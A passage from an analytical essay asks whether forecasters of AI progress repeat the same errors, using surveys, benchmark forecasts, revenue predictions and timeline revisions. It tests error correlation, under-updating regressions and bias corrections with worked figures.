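| AI Impacts, 2016 | Over 60 years between tasks and occupations | Gap | No clear direction by early 2023 |
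| AI Impacts, 2022 | Same gap between wordings | Gap | Gap |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same gap between wordings | Gap | Too slow on famous mathematics problems, otherwise gap |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Gap | Gap | Too slow on famous mathematics problems, otherwise gap |
| AI Digest, for 2025 | Gap | Criteria for biological risk | Too slow on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, too fast on SWE-bench Verified |
| LEAP, 2025 | Predicted votes reported as probabilities | Gap | Too slow on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro |
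| LEAP, spring 2026 | Gap | Gap | Probably too slow on time horizons, deadline pending |

The gap between forecasts about tasks and forecasts about occupations is the best-established recurring error. Three surveys with thousands of respondents found it by randomly assigning question wordings. Scope errors can't yet be tested for recurrence because scorers have looked for them in too few rounds. Benchmark forecasts have often been too low, but it is unclear how many independent pieces of evidence these misses provide.

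### Chance and shared causes

If a group has no bias, each outcome is equally likely to land above or below its median forecast. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that four all land on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. It takes six outcomes on the same side to bring that chance below 5%.

The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament were far from independent, because better language models decided all of them. Let q be the probability that a single advance settles all four outcomes. The chance of four misses in the same direction is q + (1 − q) × 12.5%, which is 56% if q is 50%.

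Four independent low forecasts would be about ten times as likely from a group that forecasts too low 90% of the time as from an unbiased group, which does so half the time (0.9⁴ against 0.5⁴). If one advance caused all four errors, they count as a single low forecast, which is only 1.8 times as likely from the biased group.

The same problem applies to whole rounds. Five rounds in the table had benchmark forecasts that were mostly too low: the Metaculus tournament, both Hypermind rounds, the 2022 tournament and LEAP in 2025. If the rounds were independent and equally likely to miss high or low, all five would miss on the same side about 6% of the time. But three of them included MATH and MMLU, and four covered the rapid improvement of language models in 2022 and 2023. If we count only two separate surprises, one in those years and one since reasoning models arrived, the chance that both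 fall on the same side is 50%.

The advances behind that count differed, but forecasters who repeatedly fail to allow for a new advance are still making a recurring error. In 2022, Chinchilla set the MMLU record and Minerva the MATH record, and GPT-4 was behind both new records in 2023. Reasoning models came later, and progress on FrontierMath sped up again in 2026. Forecasters couldn't have been expected to name any of these beforehand, but they could have allowed for some advance.

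The median forecasts in AI Digest's survey for 2025, where most respondents already knew about o3, missed in both directions. A bias of constant size would have shown up in 2025 as well. On FrontierMath, people who had just seen o3's jump did much better than those who forecast shortly before it, which suggests that large misses cluster around changes of pace.

### Whether forecasters update too little

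Economists have a test for this that doesn't require the errors to have any particular average. William Nordhaus argued in the 1980s that if forecasters use all their information, nobody should be able to predict their next revision from the last one. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko later turned a similar idea into a regression of errors on revisions:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + remainder

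Both forecasts must be for the same event and date. If b is zero, the revisions were the right size on average. If b is positive, outcomes tend to land further in the direction of the revision, so forecasters revised too little. If b is negative, they revised too much.

Suppose people close only a fraction G of the distance between their old forecast and the one the evidence supports, leaving a fraction 1 − G. Then b = (1 − G)/G, so a b of 1 means they moved halfway.

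In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected a score of 21% on MATH by June 2023. A year later they raised their forecast to 64.1%, and the outcome was 69.6%. The 43.1-point revision closed almost 90% of the gap, leaving an error of 5.5 points, or 0.13 times the revision. This is less impressive because Minerva had already raised the record to 50.3% when they revised. On MMLU, the same forecasters predicted a lower score than existing models could have achieved in combination.

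A regression needs more than one pair of numbers, and AI forecasting has few others to add. LEAP will be able to supply more if it repeats questions with the same deadline, as it has done for 2040. AI Impacts' forecast dates for machines that can do every task can't be used yet, because the regression needs an outcome and no such machines exist.

Nordhaus's version of the test requires only a series of forecast revisions, not outcomes. The AI Futures Project has published such a series. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved the project's forecast dates earlier because agentic coding had progressed faster than expected, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier again in August.

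In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that AIs better at research than the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. The whole group now expects them in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress.

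Three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. Starting the count in April also favours the pattern, because it leaves out February, when the group's grading of *AI 2027* pushed its dates later. The run fits forecasters who update too little, but it fits equally well with forecasters who updated fully each time on news that happened to point the same way.

A crowd's median forecast can lag behind the evidence even when everyone who revises does so fully, because other people's forecasts are out of date. This happens if, for example, only a third of a platform's users return each month. A commenter on Steinhardt's results asked whether Hypermind's poor forecasts included old ones that people never revised. If old forecasts cause the lag, the remedy is to leave them out, since the people making new ones may have no bias.

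### Whether the same people answered

A group's forecasts can also change because its members change. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023, and the number of respondents roughly quadrupled. Grace and colleagues report that inviting authors from more venues had no notable effect on opinions.

In the 2023 survey, respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Even if the sample had changed from having no such respondents to having only such respondents, the date would have moved by about 11 years, less than the actual 13. As a rough estimate, then, changes in the mix of regions can explain only a small part of the shift. The question format can't explain it either, because the format that produced the later dates in 2023 still gave an earlier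 date than both formats combined had given in 2022.

LEAP avoids the problem by basing its figures for AI's impact by 2040 on the 264 people who answered in both rounds. Of them, 15% (about 40 people) raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than a point, and the rest changed it by a point or less. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four, so the rise in the average came at least partly from many small changes. People who stay on a panel for nine months may also be more engaged than those who leave, and they may update more.

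Steinhardt's comparison across years shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. After the 2022 deadline he thought AI experts had done worse than Hypermind's forecasters, and after the 2023 deadline he thought they had done better. But his impression of the experts in 2022 came from hallway conversations, while in 2023 he used written forecasts with a small reward for accuracy. He acknowledges that the experts may have improved because they made more effort, or because those willing to register a forecast knew more.

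### Applying the last round's error to the next

A more direct test of whether an error persists is to correct the next round's forecasts by the last round's average error and see whether the score improves. If the correction makes the forecasts worse, the error wasn't stable enough to use, even if its p-value was low.

The correction can be tested on the Hypermind contest and the AI Digest survey because people forecast about a year ahead in both. It is calculated from the published medians and isn't part of either study. In log-odds, Hypermind's forecasts for June 2022 were too low by 1.94 on MATH, 0.44 on MMLU and 0.12 on videos, and too high by 0.18 on altered images. They were 0.58 too low on average, so the full correction multiplies the odds of every later forecast by about 1.8. The half correction adds 0.29 to the log-odds.

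| Forecast | Median | Full correction | Half correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 76.2% | 70.5% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 82.5% | 77.9% | 86.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 92.9% | 90.7% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 74.5% | 68.6% | 82% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.9% | 66.7% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 54.4% | 47.1% | 40.7% |
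| Average miss in points | 10.0 | 7.3 | 7.5 | |

Both corrections reduce the average miss by about a quarter. They help most on Cybench, OSWorld and MMLU, but they worsen the FrontierMath forecast, which was almost exactly right. On SWE-bench Verified the forecasters had already overshot, and the full correction increases the miss from 7 points to 12. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* advises them not to change much in response, since their reasons were mostly sound. Lowering all benchmark forecasts because of that overshoot would have been the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction.

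The gain is fragile. Correcting each benchmark by its own error, which seems natural for MATH and MMLU, would have given June 2023 forecasts of 92.5% and 80.4% and raised the average miss on the two from 10 points to 14. If Minerva had been published after the first deadline, the MATH record at that deadline would have been 7% and the average error close to zero, leaving nothing to correct. A scorer using this method has to decide how to combine the errors before seeing the next round of results.

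Small corrections are safer when there have been few rounds of forecasts. A standard approach is to correct for a fraction n/(n + v) of the average past error, where n is the number of independent surprises behind that average and v is the variance of the one-off errors divided by the variance of the lasting bias. If the two variances are equal, the correction is half the average error after one surprise and three-quarters of it after three. Nobody knows v for AI forecasts, but it is very unlikely to be small, because the same kind of forecast has missed by 20 points on one benchmark and by less than one on another.

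For yes/no questions, the scorer can fit the logit equation from the section on scoring to one round and apply it to the next. *AI Forecasting in 2026 What 11 Analyses Say* reports that this correction improved Brier scores by 0.016 for bots that make forecasts about the world in general. Those bots answer many questions, however, while a round on AI capabilities might include four or five.

### When the direction changes

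Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how a correction can backfire for an individual forecaster. She came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025 and later judged that she had been somewhat too bullish on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. In January 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, she forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

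Weeks later METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain (the 95% range ran from 5 to 66 hours), but the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I Underestimated AI Capabilities Again* (2026), Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. If she had lowered her January forecast to correct for her optimism in 2025, it would have been further off.

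The *AI 2027* scenario had the same problem on a larger scale. Its authors found that progress in 2025 had run at about two-thirds of the predicted pace and moved its later dates back accordingly. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI doing AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's figures are right. Correcting the dates for the slower pace in 2025 would have moved them away from where the authors now think they belong, although the predicted events have not happened yet.

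Revenue forecasts are a better candidate for correction, because they have been too low for two years. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2025 was too low by a factor of about 1.8. She forecast $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at the end of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July of that year.

How much to add depends on what caused the first miss, so it helps to split the error. Correcting for the whole miss would raise her $110 billion forecast to $197 billion. But part of the miss came from a starting value that was too low, $4.5 billion instead of $6.4 billion, and she had an up-to-date figure in January 2026. Correcting only her growth rate multiplies the forecast by 1.26, giving $139 billion. Her post describes $110 billion as about a fivefold rise, but five times the 2025 outcome of $30.5 billion would be $152 billion, so she may have had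 the right correction in mind but written too low a number. The December figure will show which of these estimates was closest.

Cotra chose not to make a correction in her other forecasts for 2026. In January she had listed ten tasks, five she thought 80% likely and five she thought 20% likely. By 13 August, three of the likely tasks were done or probably done. One of the unlikely ones was arguably done, since AI had found publishable mathematics, though it had not written the paper. She concluded in *Hurtling through 2026* that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

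If the chance of completing each task had been spread evenly over the year, about three of the ten would have been expected by then, so three or four is only weak evidence of a faster pace. The evidence is stronger if she expected most of the successes late in the year, when AI would be better. She decided not to automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the full automation of AI research. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI systems do better on such tasks than on vaguer ones.

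The AI Digest's survey for 2026 will allow a fairer test than the one in the table, because the same organisers asked a similar audience about similar things. According to the AI Futures Project, it closed on 25 January, and its questions are about the end of December, so it can't be scored yet. Someone could still publish corrections now. Based on the 2025 results, these would raise the odds of each benchmark score by about 30% and expected revenue growth by about 40%, and divide the expected share of Americans who name technology as the country's top problem by three. Applying them in full would assume that the 2025 errors will recur at the same size, while halving the corrections would allow for the possibility that most of the errors were one-off. Both versions, and the uncorrected medians, can be scored in January 2027.
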